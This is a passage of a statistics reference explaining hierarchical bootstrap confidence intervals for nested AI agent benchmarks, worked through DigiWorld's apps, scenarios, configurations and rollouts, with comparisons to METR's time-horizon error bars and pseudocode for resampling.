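# Hierarchical bootstrap confidence intervals for benchmark suites with nested sources of variance

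## Why is one benchmark score uncertain in several ways?

Researchers usually summarize an AI system's performance on a benchmark suite, a collection of test tasks, with one number, such as the share of tasks the system completed. That number would change a little if they ran the same suite again, and it would also change if they had written different tasks. The hierarchical bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating the size of these changes. It is suited to results that are nested in layers, with several attempts within each test setting, several settings within each task and several tasks within each application. The analyst repeatedly resamples the recorded results layer by layer, recomputes the score each time, and uses the spread of those scores to form a confidence interval.

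The running example is DigiWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping, typing and scrolling. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, Meta, May 2026) introduced DigiWorld and a hierarchical bootstrap for scoring it.

### The layers of DigiWorld

DigiWorld's top layer has 15 purpose-built Android apps, including an email client, a banking app, a music player and a parking app. Each app has its own scenarios, which are task templates such as "send an amount to a recipient". The suite's 387 scenarios are spread unevenly across the apps, with 14 each for the music and food-delivery apps and 58 for the e-commerce app.

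To run a scenario, the evaluator has to fill in its details, and these vary along four axes:

- the task parameters (send $50 or $200, to this person or that one);
- the data profile, meaning the accounts, messages and history already stored in the app;
- the visual theme, such as light or dark;
- the screen on which the app opens.

A configuration is one choice on every axis. The 387 scenarios have over 4,300 sets of task parameters between them, and each app has roughly ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens, which gives over four million combinations. Automated checks exclude those in which the task is impossible or already done, leaving over 3.2 million verified configurations, or more than 8,000 per scenario.

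The lowest level is the rollout, which is one attempt by the agent at one configuration. A program compares the app's database before and after the attempt and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Two rollouts of the same configuration can end differently because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. D'Oro and colleagues separate this randomness from the variability of the environment because the first shows how reliably the agent solves one particular problem, and the second shows how well it copes across problems.

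Nobody runs every configuration. By the paper's estimate, a practical evaluation uses 20 rollouts for each of the 387 scenarios, or 7,740 per model, which can cover fewer than one in 400 configurations. So the score depends partly on which configurations the evaluator happened to draw. It also depends on the agent's luck in each attempt and on which scenarios the benchmark's designers happened to write.

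### From rollouts to a suite score

D'Oro and colleagues compute the headline number in two steps. They first average all the 0s and 1s recorded within an app a, across its scenarios, configurations and rollouts, to get that app's success rate p̄_a. The suite score is then the plain average of those rates over the A apps:

θ̂ = (p̄_1 + p̄_2 + … + p̄_A) / A

A simpler alternative is the pooled fraction, which is all successes divided by all rollouts. It equals the suite score when every app contributes the same number of rollouts. DigiWorld's apps have different numbers of scenarios, so the two measures can differ if every scenario gets the same number of rollouts. The e-commerce app would then make up 15% of the pooled fraction (58 of 387 scenarios) but only 6.7% of the suite score (one of 15 apps). If an agent succeeded 20% of the time in the e-commerce app and 60% of the time in every other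 app, its suite score would be 57.3% and its pooled fraction 54.0%.

The choice of how to weight categories also arises in other benchmarks. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark of sensory prediction for foods, reports a pooled accuracy over 935 pairs of products from 24 categories. Giving each category equal weight instead lowered accuracy by 0 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The best model stayed first, and the order of the rest changed only modestly. *PaintBench* (2026), which tests image editing, gives its four categories equal weight in the headline figure.

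Weighting apps equally keeps a large app from dominating, but it makes scenarios count unequally. One music scenario carries 1/210 of the DigiWorld suite score and one e-commerce scenario 1/870, so an unusually hard or easy template in the music app shifts the suite score about four times as much as one in the e-commerce app.

### Confidence intervals and the ordinary bootstrap

A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that is meant to contain some true quantity, the target. Its percentage describes the method rather than any single range. If researchers repeated a whole experiment a thousand times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 950 of the intervals should contain the target. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that actually contain the target. If a nominal 95% method has only 60% coverage, its intervals are usually too narrow.

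*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population and aims to estimate the average score over that population. For simple data, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed average and the population average, is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When scores are 0 or 1, with average p over n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n).

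The bootstrap replaces the formula with computation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the ordinary version, for a sample of n observations:

1. Draw n observations from the sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the average of this new sample.
3. Repeat many times, say 10,000.
4. Take the middle 95% of the 10,000 averages. This range is the percentile interval.

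His example is ten half-hours of basic-channel television with an average of 9.21 minutes of commercials, for which the percentile interval runs from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes. Ideally one would draw many fresh samples from the population and see how much the average varies. Because the population is not available, the procedure draws from the observed sample instead. The resampled averages centre on the observed average, not the true one, so they cannot improve the estimate and are useful only for judging its precision.

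The sample that stands in for the population is also slightly less varied than the population. For an average, this makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((n−1)/n), about 5% at n = 10, and the percentile interval has further small-sample problems. When the analyst resamples each group separately, the factor depends on the size of each group, however large the total. Hesterberg recalls a survey of welfare fraud with two subjects per group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been 71% of its proper size. With eight scenarios in each app, it would be 94%.

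The bootstrap extends easily from a simple average to a suite score. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, resample the test items within each task of an image benchmark, recompute each task's accuracy, and average over tasks as the benchmark does. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores give the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary question sets, where the formula works, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes. A suite with DigiWorld's layers is a fair candidate for that exception. Hesterberg generally advises resampling in the way the original data arose, and DigiWorld's rollouts came in batches that share a configuration, inside larger batches that share a scenario, rather than one by one from a single large pool.

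### An additive model of the layers

How much the batches matter depends on how much they differ. For the case with two layers, Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question more than once shrinks only the second part. If question difficulty is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

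DigiWorld needs one more layer. The simplest model adds the effects up. For a given app, scenario and configuration,

success probability = app mean + scenario effect + configuration effect

The scenario effect is positive for an easy template and negative for a hard one, and the configuration effect is likewise positive or negative for one concrete setting of that template. The two effects are independent, with mean zero and variances σ_s² and σ_c². Each rollout scores 1 with the given success probability p and 0 otherwise. The difference between this outcome and p is rollout noise, which has variance p(1−p), and σ_r² is the average of that variance over the suite.

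A balanced suite has A apps, S scenarios per app, C configurations per scenario and R rollouts per configuration. We keep the apps fixed, as D'Oro and colleagues do, so the app means are constants and contribute no variance. The rest of the derivation uses one rule, that the average of n independent quantities, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n.

Start inside one app. Its success rate averages over S scenario effects, which contribute σ_s²/S. The number of rollouts does not appear in this term, because all C × R rollouts of a scenario share the same scenario effect, and averaging a constant leaves it as it was. There are S × C configuration effects, contributing σ_c²/(SC), and S × C × R independent pieces of rollout noise, contributing σ_r²/(SCR). The suite score averages A such app rates, which are independent of one another, so each term is divided by A once more:

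Var(θ̂) = σ_s²/(AS) + σ_c²/(ASC) + σ_r²/(ASCR)

Each variance component shrinks as the number of separate units in its own layer grows. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) has the same structure in a different field. It trains a learning algorithm from several random seeds, tests each trained copy in several environments and records several trajectories in each. Its variance formula has the same three terms, with seeds in place of scenarios. The paper notes that a naive bootstrap over all trajectories divides every component by the total number of trajectories, which understates the seeds' contribution by a factor equal to the number of trajectories per seed.

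The additive model can give probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If scenario effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, about a quarter of the scenarios in an app with a mean of 0.16 would have negative success probabilities. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoid this in their analysis of 22 agent benchmarks by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which has no upper or lower limit. They warn that bell-curve approximations to 0-or-1 data mislead most when scores cluster near the minimum or maximum. But a suite score needs a standard error for an average success rate, and variances on the log-odds scale do not convert directly into one. The formula above needs effects that average zero, are independent between units and have the stated variances. A skewed distribution that keeps success probabilities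 between 0 and 1 can meet these conditions, so the effects do not have to follow a bell curve.

### What the formula gives for DigiWorld

D'Oro and colleagues simulate a reduced DigiWorld with 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 rollouts per configuration, for a total of 9,720 rollouts. They use real evaluation runs to estimate σ_s at about 0.25, σ_c at about 0.05, and app success rates between 0.16 and 0.62, with a mean of 0.41.

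The following calculation illustrates the formula with those inputs and is not a result from their paper. The value it needs for σ_r² can be calculated from the other numbers. A rollout picked at random from a suite with a mean of 0.41 has total variance 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242. Subtracting 0.0625 for scenarios, 0.0025 for configurations and about 0.018 for differences between apps (assuming their rates are spread evenly over the range) leaves about 0.16 for σ_r².

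| Layer | Variance component | Separate units | Contribution to the score's variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.0625 | 120 | 0.000521 | 96.8% |
| Configurations | 0.0025 | 3,240 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| Rollouts | 0.16 | 9,720 | 0.000016 | 3.1% |

The contributions add up to 0.000538, so the standard error is the square root of that, or about 0.023. A 95% interval would extend about 4.5 percentage points on either side of the score.

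Treating the 9,720 rollouts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.242/9,720), or about 0.005, and an interval of about one point on either side. An ordinary bootstrap that pools all the rollouts would give nearly the same standard error. If the true standard error is 0.023, an interval that narrow contains the target only about a third of the time.

Nearly all of the gap comes from variance between scenarios. The coin-flip calculation divides this variance by 9,720, the total number of runs, but the suite contains only 120 scenarios. Running a hard scenario 81 times gives a very precise estimate of its difficulty but no information about how hard another scenario would be. The simulated suite has about the same standard error as 450 independent coin flips.

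Scenario differences add less uncertainty to the full DigiWorld score than to the smaller simulated suite's, because DigiWorld has more scenarios. With its actual scenario counts per app, and assuming σ_s = 0.25 in every app, these differences alone produce a standard error of about 0.014. That is still nearly three times the coin-flip standard error for the smaller suite.

The same effect appears in real language-model tests. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent, but 1.34 points, about three times as large, after accounting for questions that share a passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction raised the standard error by only 10%, so the effect has to be measured for each suite.

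Tasks are not always the largest source of raw variation. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems for agents, attributes 52.3% of the variance in its scores to task difficulty. But *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents and models repeated trials as nested within scenarios, finds that scenario is not the dominant source. A source's share of the raw variation is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the uncertainty of the final score. In the DigiWorld calculation, the noise in a single rollout has a variance of 0.16, more than twice the 0.0625 for scenario effects, but it accounts for only 3% of the score's variance because the score averages 81 rollouts for every scenario.

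## What does the interval make a claim about, and should apps be resampled?

The variance formula for DigiWorld kept the apps fixed and let the scenarios vary, but the data don't require that choice. The same 0s and 1s yield a narrow or wide interval depending on what the evaluator wants to claim about the agent, so the evaluator has to decide what to claim before choosing which layers to resample.

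### Three possible targets

A suite score can serve as an estimate of at least three different quantities:

- the same-suite target, which is the agent's expected score on exactly the scenarios and configurations that the evaluator ran;
- the new-scenario target, which is its expected score on other scenarios and configurations in the same apps, such as a banking task that the designers could have written but didn't;
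- the new-app target, which is its expected score across a wider population of apps, with these 15 as a sample.

A layer is fixed if the claim concerns only its present members, and random if they stand for a wider population.

| Target | Apps | Scenarios | Configurations | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same suite | fixed | fixed | fixed | random |
| New scenarios | fixed | random | random | random |
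| New apps | random | random | random | random |

The bootstrap resamples the random layers and keeps the fixed ones unchanged, so differences within a fixed layer don't widen the interval, however large they are. An evaluator could also mix the two within a benchmark, keeping the 387 scenarios fixed and resampling the configurations, to estimate how the agent would do on the same templates with fresh data and themes.

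*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy corresponds to the same-suite target. Generalized accuracy is ambiguous for a suite like DigiWorld, because "similar questions" could mean more scenarios in the same apps or scenarios in other apps.

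According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that publication, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, and some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard-error formula that Miller uses for simple data gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include variation in difficulty between questions, and a claim about benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed.

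Some researchers deliberately limit their intervals to the items they tested. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, tested seven language models on questions about Australian farm soils. One task was to apply a given equation to 120 invented cases, and another was to say which of two paddocks had more soil carbon, for 300 pairs. Each model answered every item 20 times, and the 95% intervals for accuracy reflect only the variation between those repeated answers. The paper states that they exclude the uncertainty from sampling additional paddocks, scenarios or pairs.

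That seems right for the equation task. The researchers built its 120 cases as matched versions of 30 scenarios to test whether changing the units would cause errors, and that comparison doesn't depend on a wider population of cases. The paddock task is less clear-cut. Its 300 pairs are a simple random sample from all 47,278 possible pairs, so the study could have made a claim about the rest. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the choice of pairs could add about 3 points on either side of a 92% accuracy, if a model were always right or always wrong on any given pair and no two pairs shared a paddock. For comparison, the seven models' accuracies range only from 90.5% to 94.6%.

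### The case for keeping apps fixed

D'Oro and colleagues choose the new-scenario target for DigiWorld. They never resample apps because the apps are a curated population, not a random sample, and because keeping them fixed ensures that every app contributes equally, regardless of how many scenarios it contains.

The way the designers built the suite partly supports the first reason. The 15 apps span seven domains, with three apps for shopping and two each for communication, finance, entertainment, on-demand services, travel and smart living. If an analyst draws 15 apps with replacement, a typical resample will omit about five of the originals. By this reference's calculation, 59% of resamples would lack at least one entire domain. A suite that followed the designers' plan would always include communication apps, for example, so if domains differ in difficulty, simple resampling exaggerates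 how different the suite could have been.

The argument that apps should not be resampled because they contribute equally is weaker. Apps count equally because the suite score averages their rates, and it still does so when the apps are resampled. Each draw has a weight of 1/15, and each original app appears once per resample on average. Resampling the apps widens the interval but does not change the score.

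Treating the apps as fixed also suits many practical questions. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of an agent does better on DigiWorld does not need to consider other apps.

### The case for resampling them

Readers often also want to know how an agent will do on apps outside the suite. Someone who installs a phone agent will use it with their own bank's app and email client, neither of which is in DigiWorld. If they use the suite score to predict how the agent will do on those apps, the differences between apps are part of their uncertainty.

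D'Oro and colleagues give readers some reason to take it that way. They criticize toy interfaces for lacking the realism needed to predict performance in deployment. They also argue that a tight interval for one configuration misses the quantity of interest, the agent's expected performance "across the full space of realistic conditions". This is an argument for varying configurations, but it seems to apply to varying apps as well, since other apps are also realistic conditions.

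The suite interval does not allow for differences between apps, although the paper's remark that "app-level variance dominates the uncertainty budget" could suggest that it does. That remark is based on the intervals for individual apps, which are wide even after thousands of rollouts. Those intervals come from resampling scenarios, configurations and rollouts inside one app, and the suite interval combines the same kinds of variation. If an agent succeeded on 16% of attempts in one app and 62% in another, that gap would not widen the suite interval.

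### How much the choice matters for DigiWorld

The following calculation belongs to this reference. It starts from the earlier estimate for the full suite, which combined DigiWorld's real scenario counts with σ_s = 0.25 in every app. With the apps fixed, and S_a for the number of scenarios in app a, the variance from scenarios is

Var(θ̂) = (σ_s²/A²) × (1/S_1 + … + 1/S_A) = (0.0625/225) × 0.670 = 0.000186

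This gives the standard error of about 0.014 found earlier and a 95% interval of the score plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. The calculation omits configuration and rollout noise because they would add only about 0.2 points to that margin at 20 rollouts per scenario.

If the apps are random, their own variation comes on top. Write σ_a for the standard deviation of the app means across the wider population of apps, and assume it is 0.13. That is roughly the spread of app rates distributed evenly between 0.16 and 0.62, the range D'Oro and colleagues used in their simulation. Then

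Var(θ̂) = σ_a²/A + 0.000186 = 0.0169/15 + 0.000186 = 0.00131

The standard error rises to 0.036 and the interval widens to plus or minus 7.1 points. For the same-suite target, with 20 rollouts per scenario and the rollout variance of 0.16 estimated earlier, the margin would be about 1 point. So the same score could have a margin of 1, 3 or 7 points, each defensible for its own target.

The value of 0.13 is only a guess for the wider population, and it may be slightly high even for these apps. Each app's rate is measured on a limited number of scenarios, so some of the spread between measured rates is scenario noise. Removing that noise would reduce the margin from 7.1 points to about 6.6.

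Adding scenarios would only slightly reduce the margin for the new-app target. Even with unlimited scenarios in each of the 15 apps, the margin would still be about 6.6 points under the original assumption. To reduce it to 2.7 points, the designers would need about 106 apps with DigiWorld's present mix of sizes.

### METR resamples the top layer

METR, a research non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, made the opposite choice from D'Oro and colleagues. Its headline number is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks and about eight attempts per agent at each. Similar tasks belong to the same family, such as writing scripts that convert data between formats.

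METR's task families correspond to DigiWorld's apps, its tasks to scenarios, and its attempts to rollouts. Kwa and colleagues computed their error bars from 10,000 bootstrap samples, resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts. For each sample, they refit the curve of success probability against human time and read off the time at which it crosses 50%. They weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate, and recompute the weights for each sample.

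The resulting intervals are wide. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author reported having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. According to a March note (METR, 2026), the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

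The March note also shows that a few tasks can change an estimate substantially. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of METR's total, cut the estimated horizon of the later Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning research problems. For most other models the change was within 5 to 10%. An interval computed with the tasks held fixed would not reflect this sensitivity.

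The intervals have had one partial check. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the new estimates generally fell within the earlier intervals. This was a lenient test because most of the old tasks remained in the new suite. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian allowed this relationship to curve and found it nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Their curves predicted held-out results better and substantially changed the estimated horizons of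 six systems in the 2-to-15-minute range. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

Resampling cannot fix this problem. All 10,000 bootstrap samples are fitted with the same straight-line model, so if the line has the wrong shape, every refitted horizon is affected and the interval is in the wrong place. A wrong shape would not mean that METR resampled the wrong layers. Nguyen and Fithian did not test how often the intervals contain a known true horizon, and their curves nearly coincide with the straight line for the strongest systems. That fits with the March note, which tried a range of other curves, focusing on Opus 4.6, and found that reasonable choices generally gave horizons inside the intervals.

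### Too few apps for a dependable bootstrap

METR's current suite has 79 task families, while DigiWorld has 15 apps, which is a small sample for estimating how much apps in general differ.

With 15 apps, an ordinary percentile interval is about 12% too narrow, for two reasons. The bootstrap standard error is about 3% too small because of the small-sample shrinkage that Hesterberg described. The larger error comes from treating the spread between apps as known. If app rates are normally distributed, an estimate of their standard deviation from 15 apps is typically off by about 19%. The standard remedy is Student's t distribution, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.14, but the percentile interval does not include this correction.

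Under these fairly favorable assumptions, and if the apps are a random sample, a nominal 95% interval from resampling apps would have about 92% coverage with 15 apps, 90% with ten and 85% with five. These figures are approximate and were calculated for this reference. Using the t multiplier increases DigiWorld's margin from 7.1 points to 7.8.

Simulations give slightly worse results. *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024) tested a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, on regression models for grouped data. Coverage was just below 90% with 15 groups, and between 90% and 95% with 50 or 75. The paper cites advice that 20 to 50 groups may be necessary.

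Fewer clusters than the threshold can sometimes be enough. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) repeats a common recommendation of 30 to 50 clusters, but reports reliable intervals in simulations with only five row groups and five column groups, where each observation belongs to one of each. Those simulations had cells of fixed size and a normally distributed estimate, whereas DigiWorld's apps form a single list with very uneven numbers of scenarios, so the result may not carry over.

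Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap when they have few groups. It keeps every group in the sample and randomly flips the sign of each group's deviations from the fitted model. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to these methods, reports that the method sometimes works remarkably well with very few groups, but tends to perform worse as groups become fewer or more unlike one another. The usual sign flips allow only 2^G possible samples for G groups, or 32 for five groups.

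Running more bootstrap replicates doesn't help, because it only describes the same 15 apps more exactly. Suppose one app in ten in the wider population has a design that makes the agent fail every task. A random sample of 15 apps would contain none of these about one time in five. Resamples of that suite couldn't include one either, so the interval would be too optimistic and nothing in the data would show it.

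The problem can be worse than in DigiWorld. Zhao reanalysed METR's data by resampling only task families, and in the older version of the suite some models had results from as few as five families. Zhao excluded any interval for which more than 5% of the bootstrap draws failed basic checks on the fitted model. The checks are a sensible precaution, but they don't correct for having so few families.

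Keeping apps fixed avoids most of this difficulty, because the highest level being resampled is then the 387 scenarios. The interval is more dependable, but it applies only to the apps in the benchmark.

### Curated apps are not a random sample either way

Neither treating the apps as fixed nor resampling them makes them a random or representative sample of apps. D'Oro and colleagues apply this objection only to the apps, but it also applies to the scenarios, which the benchmark's designers also wrote and which the bootstrap does resample. Only the configurations, which the evaluator draws from prepared pools, and the rollouts involve random selection.

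Treating scenarios as random means assuming that the designers could just as easily have written other templates of the same kind. That is fairly reasonable for an e-commerce app that already has 58 of them. The equivalent assumption for apps is harder to justify, because each domain has only two or three apps and the designers picked the domains to be different.

The direction of any bias is hard to guess. The same team built all 15 apps by hand with the same software framework, React Native. If this shared style suits an agent, all 15 success rates will be too high together. The bootstrap can't reveal that, because its resampled scores centre on the observed score. The shared style could also make the apps more alike than those of 15 separate companies, in which case even the 7-point margin would be too small. But deliberately spreading the apps over seven domains may have made them more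 varied than the apps a typical person uses.

METR's larger number of families doesn't remove the problem. In its January note, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. It acknowledges that this could bias the selection and that the distribution behind the suite is "not super well-defined". Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative. On its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is already above that.

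Resampling DigiWorld's apps can estimate, at most, how much the score would change if a similar team built another 15 apps from a similar brief. An agent's success rate on the apps people actually have on their phones could differ from the score by more than that.

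## How is the hierarchical bootstrap carried out?

The bootstrap holds DigiWorld's apps fixed and treats the other three layers (scenarios, configurations and rollouts) as random. Each resample simulates repeating the whole evaluation with newly written scenarios, newly drawn configurations and new rollouts.

### The algorithm

The analyst starts from a list of every rollout, with its outcome, app, scenario and configuration. As before, S_a is the number of scenarios in app a.

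1. In the first app, draw S_a scenarios at random, with replacement.
2. For each drawn scenario, draw as many configurations as it originally had, with replacement, from that scenario's own configurations.
3. For each drawn configuration, draw as many rollouts as it originally had, with replacement, from that configuration's own rollouts.
4. Average all the drawn rollouts to get the app's resampled success rate.
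5. Do the same for the other apps, then average the app rates. The result is one resampled suite score, and the whole pass is one replicate.
6. Repeat B times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B scores are the ends of the 95% interval.

In pseudocode:

```
repeat B times:
    for each app a:
        outcomes = empty list
        repeat S_a times:
            s = random scenario of app a
            repeat (number of configurations of s) times:
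                c = random configuration of s
                repeat (number of rollouts of c) times:
                    add a random rollout of c to outcomes
        rate[a] = mean of outcomes
    store the mean of rate over all apps
interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored scores
```

If a scenario is drawn twice, each copy needs fresh draws of configurations and rollouts, as in the inner loops above. If the second copy reused the first copy's draws, the lower layers would contribute nearly twice as much variance as they should. At step 2, D'Oro and colleagues draw the values on each axis separately, while this simpler version draws whole configurations.

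### One replicate by hand

Take a toy suite with two apps. Every scenario has two configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration twice.

| App | Scenario | First configuration | Second configuration | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | D | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | E | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |

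App 1 has 5 successes in 12 rollouts, a rate of 0.417, and app 2 has 4 in 8, a rate of 0.5. The suite score is the average of the two rates, 0.458. The pooled fraction is 9 out of 20, or 0.45.

For the replicate, suppose the three draws of scenarios in app 1 give B, A and B again, and the two draws in app 2 give E both times. The rest of the draws might go like this:

| App | Drawn scenario | Drawn configurations | Drawn rollouts | Successes |
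|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | first, first | 1, 1 and 0, 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | A | second, first | 1, 1 and 1, 1 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | B | second, first | 0, 0 and 0, 0 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | E | first, second | 0, 1 and 0, 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | E | second, second | 0, 0 and 0, 0 | 0 of 4 |

App 1 now has 7 successes in 12 (0.583) and app 2 has 1 in 8 (0.125), so the resampled suite score is 0.354. Scenario B had one success in four real attempts, but one of its copies has three successes and the other has none. In the third row, the configuration with outcomes 1 and 0 had its 0 drawn twice. App 2 scored low mainly because its easier scenario, D, was not drawn.

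This example is small enough to work out the probability of every possible resampled score. Based on those probabilities, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 0.125 and 0.813. An interval that wide is nearly useless, but it is expected with only five scenarios.

### Unequal counts

Apps can have different numbers of scenarios because the analyst resamples each app separately. In every replicate, the analyst draws 14 times from the 14 scenarios in DigiWorld's music app and 58 times from the 58 in its e-commerce app, then gives each app's rate a weight of 1/15, as in the real score. If the analyst instead drew 387 scenarios from a single pool, the number of music scenarios would vary across replicates, typically by three or four either way.

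Unequal counts at lower levels need more care because the score depends on how the rollouts are averaged. Suppose one scenario has 5 successes in 20 rollouts and another has 4 in 5. Averaging all 25 rollouts gives 36%, while averaging the two scenarios' rates gives 52.5%. D'Oro and colleagues define an app's rate as the average over all its rollouts, so a bootstrap for their score has to do the same. A program that averages layer by layer would instead give an interval for the average of the scenarios' rates.

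*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of forecasting several time series together. Some of its bootstraps resample datasets, then the items within each dataset, then the starting points of the forecasts. These bootstraps average in stages, but the paper's headline scores do not, so the results can differ when items have unequal numbers of starting points. The paper labels those intervals as belonging to the staged average. For direct comparisons between its main methods, it recomputes the exact headline statistic in every resample. This seems to be the better practice.

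It is also not obvious how many units to draw from a small group. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of a blood test for pigs, keeps each subject's original number of observations, so the total size of a resample varies with the subjects drawn. The algorithm above does the same. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of a bird that sang much less than the others in an experiment. Whether its songs should count for less in every resample depends on the hypothesis being tested. For a benchmark, the answer depends on how the score weights scenarios.

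### Layers that are switched off or have one member

If the evaluator runs every scenario only in its default setting, each scenario has one configuration, and step 2 always draws it. The code needs no change, and the procedure amounts to resampling scenarios and then rollouts.

The same goes for step 3 when each configuration has a single rollout. The agent's luck still affects the interval, because it makes configurations look more different from one another than they are, and step 2 captures this extra spread. But the analyst can't tell how much of the spread between configurations is due to luck.

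*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents tune the settings of machine-learning systems, resamples tasks within fixed research categories. Some agents were run only once, and the paper warns that their intervals reflect only the choice of tasks, not "uncertainty across repeated API executions". This warning is useful because it discourages readers from treating the intervals as a measure of repeatability. But if runs on different tasks are independent, random variation between runs adds to the spread between tasks, so the intervals do include it.

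If the highest random layer has only one member, the interval leaves out that layer's variation, because no layer above it can capture it. For example, if an app had only one scenario, every resample would contain that scenario, and the interval would not reflect how much scenarios differ.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can play the part of a customer. Each model had to follow 500 workflows, which are sets of booking instructions, and its score is the share it followed exactly. The paper groups the models by size and, for a group with several models, resamples models and then workflows. The small and large groups have one model each, so for them it resamples only workflows. With the basic prompt, the margins are 3.8 points for the small group, 3.1 for the large group and 9.9 for the medium group,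 which has two models.

The medium group's margin of 9.9 points reflects the gap between its two models. One scored 72.6%, and the group average of 81.0% implies about 89.4% for the other. When the bootstrap draws two models from two, a quarter of the resamples contain only the weaker model and a quarter only the stronger, so the interval has to stretch from one score to the other. A rough calculation made for this reference on that basis also gives 9.9 points. The same table lists the other two groups' margins, 3.1 and 3.8 points, but those don't account for differences between models.

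### How many replicates

The percentiles come from random resamples, so two analysts with the same data will get slightly different intervals. Increasing the number of resamples, B, reduces this difference. D'Oro and colleagues tried values from 100 to 2,000 in a simulation and found that the interval's width changed by less than 0.1 percentage points beyond B = 300. They used 300 by default in simulations, 500 in one of the main simulations, and 1,000 for the published DigiWorld results.

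That stability is presumably an average over many simulated experiments, because a single interval varies more. If the resampled scores roughly follow a bell curve, the typical error in each endpoint is about 2.7 standard errors divided by √B. The full DigiWorld suite has a standard error of about 1.4 points by the earlier estimate, so each endpoint would typically be off by 0.22 points with 300 replicates, 0.12 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. One thousand replicates are enough for a margin of error of nearly 3 points, but they may not be enough when an endpoint falls close to a value that matters, such as zero for a difference between two agents.

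The number of bootstrap replicates varies widely. Teja and colleagues use 1,000, Choi and colleagues use 10,000, and *AgentHPOBench* uses 20,000. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for language agents that use tools, uses between 2,500 and 10,000, depending on the analysis. One set of its intervals did not change when the number of replicates rose from 500 to 2,500.

There is little reason to use fewer replicates to save computation. For DigiWorld's 7,740 rollouts, 10,000 replicates require about 77 million random draws of a 0 or a 1, which is a small job for an ordinary computer. The rollouts take a few hours even when many run in parallel. Running the bootstrap twice with different random seeds is a simple way to check whether the endpoints agree to the number of digits in the report.

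### Other suite statistics

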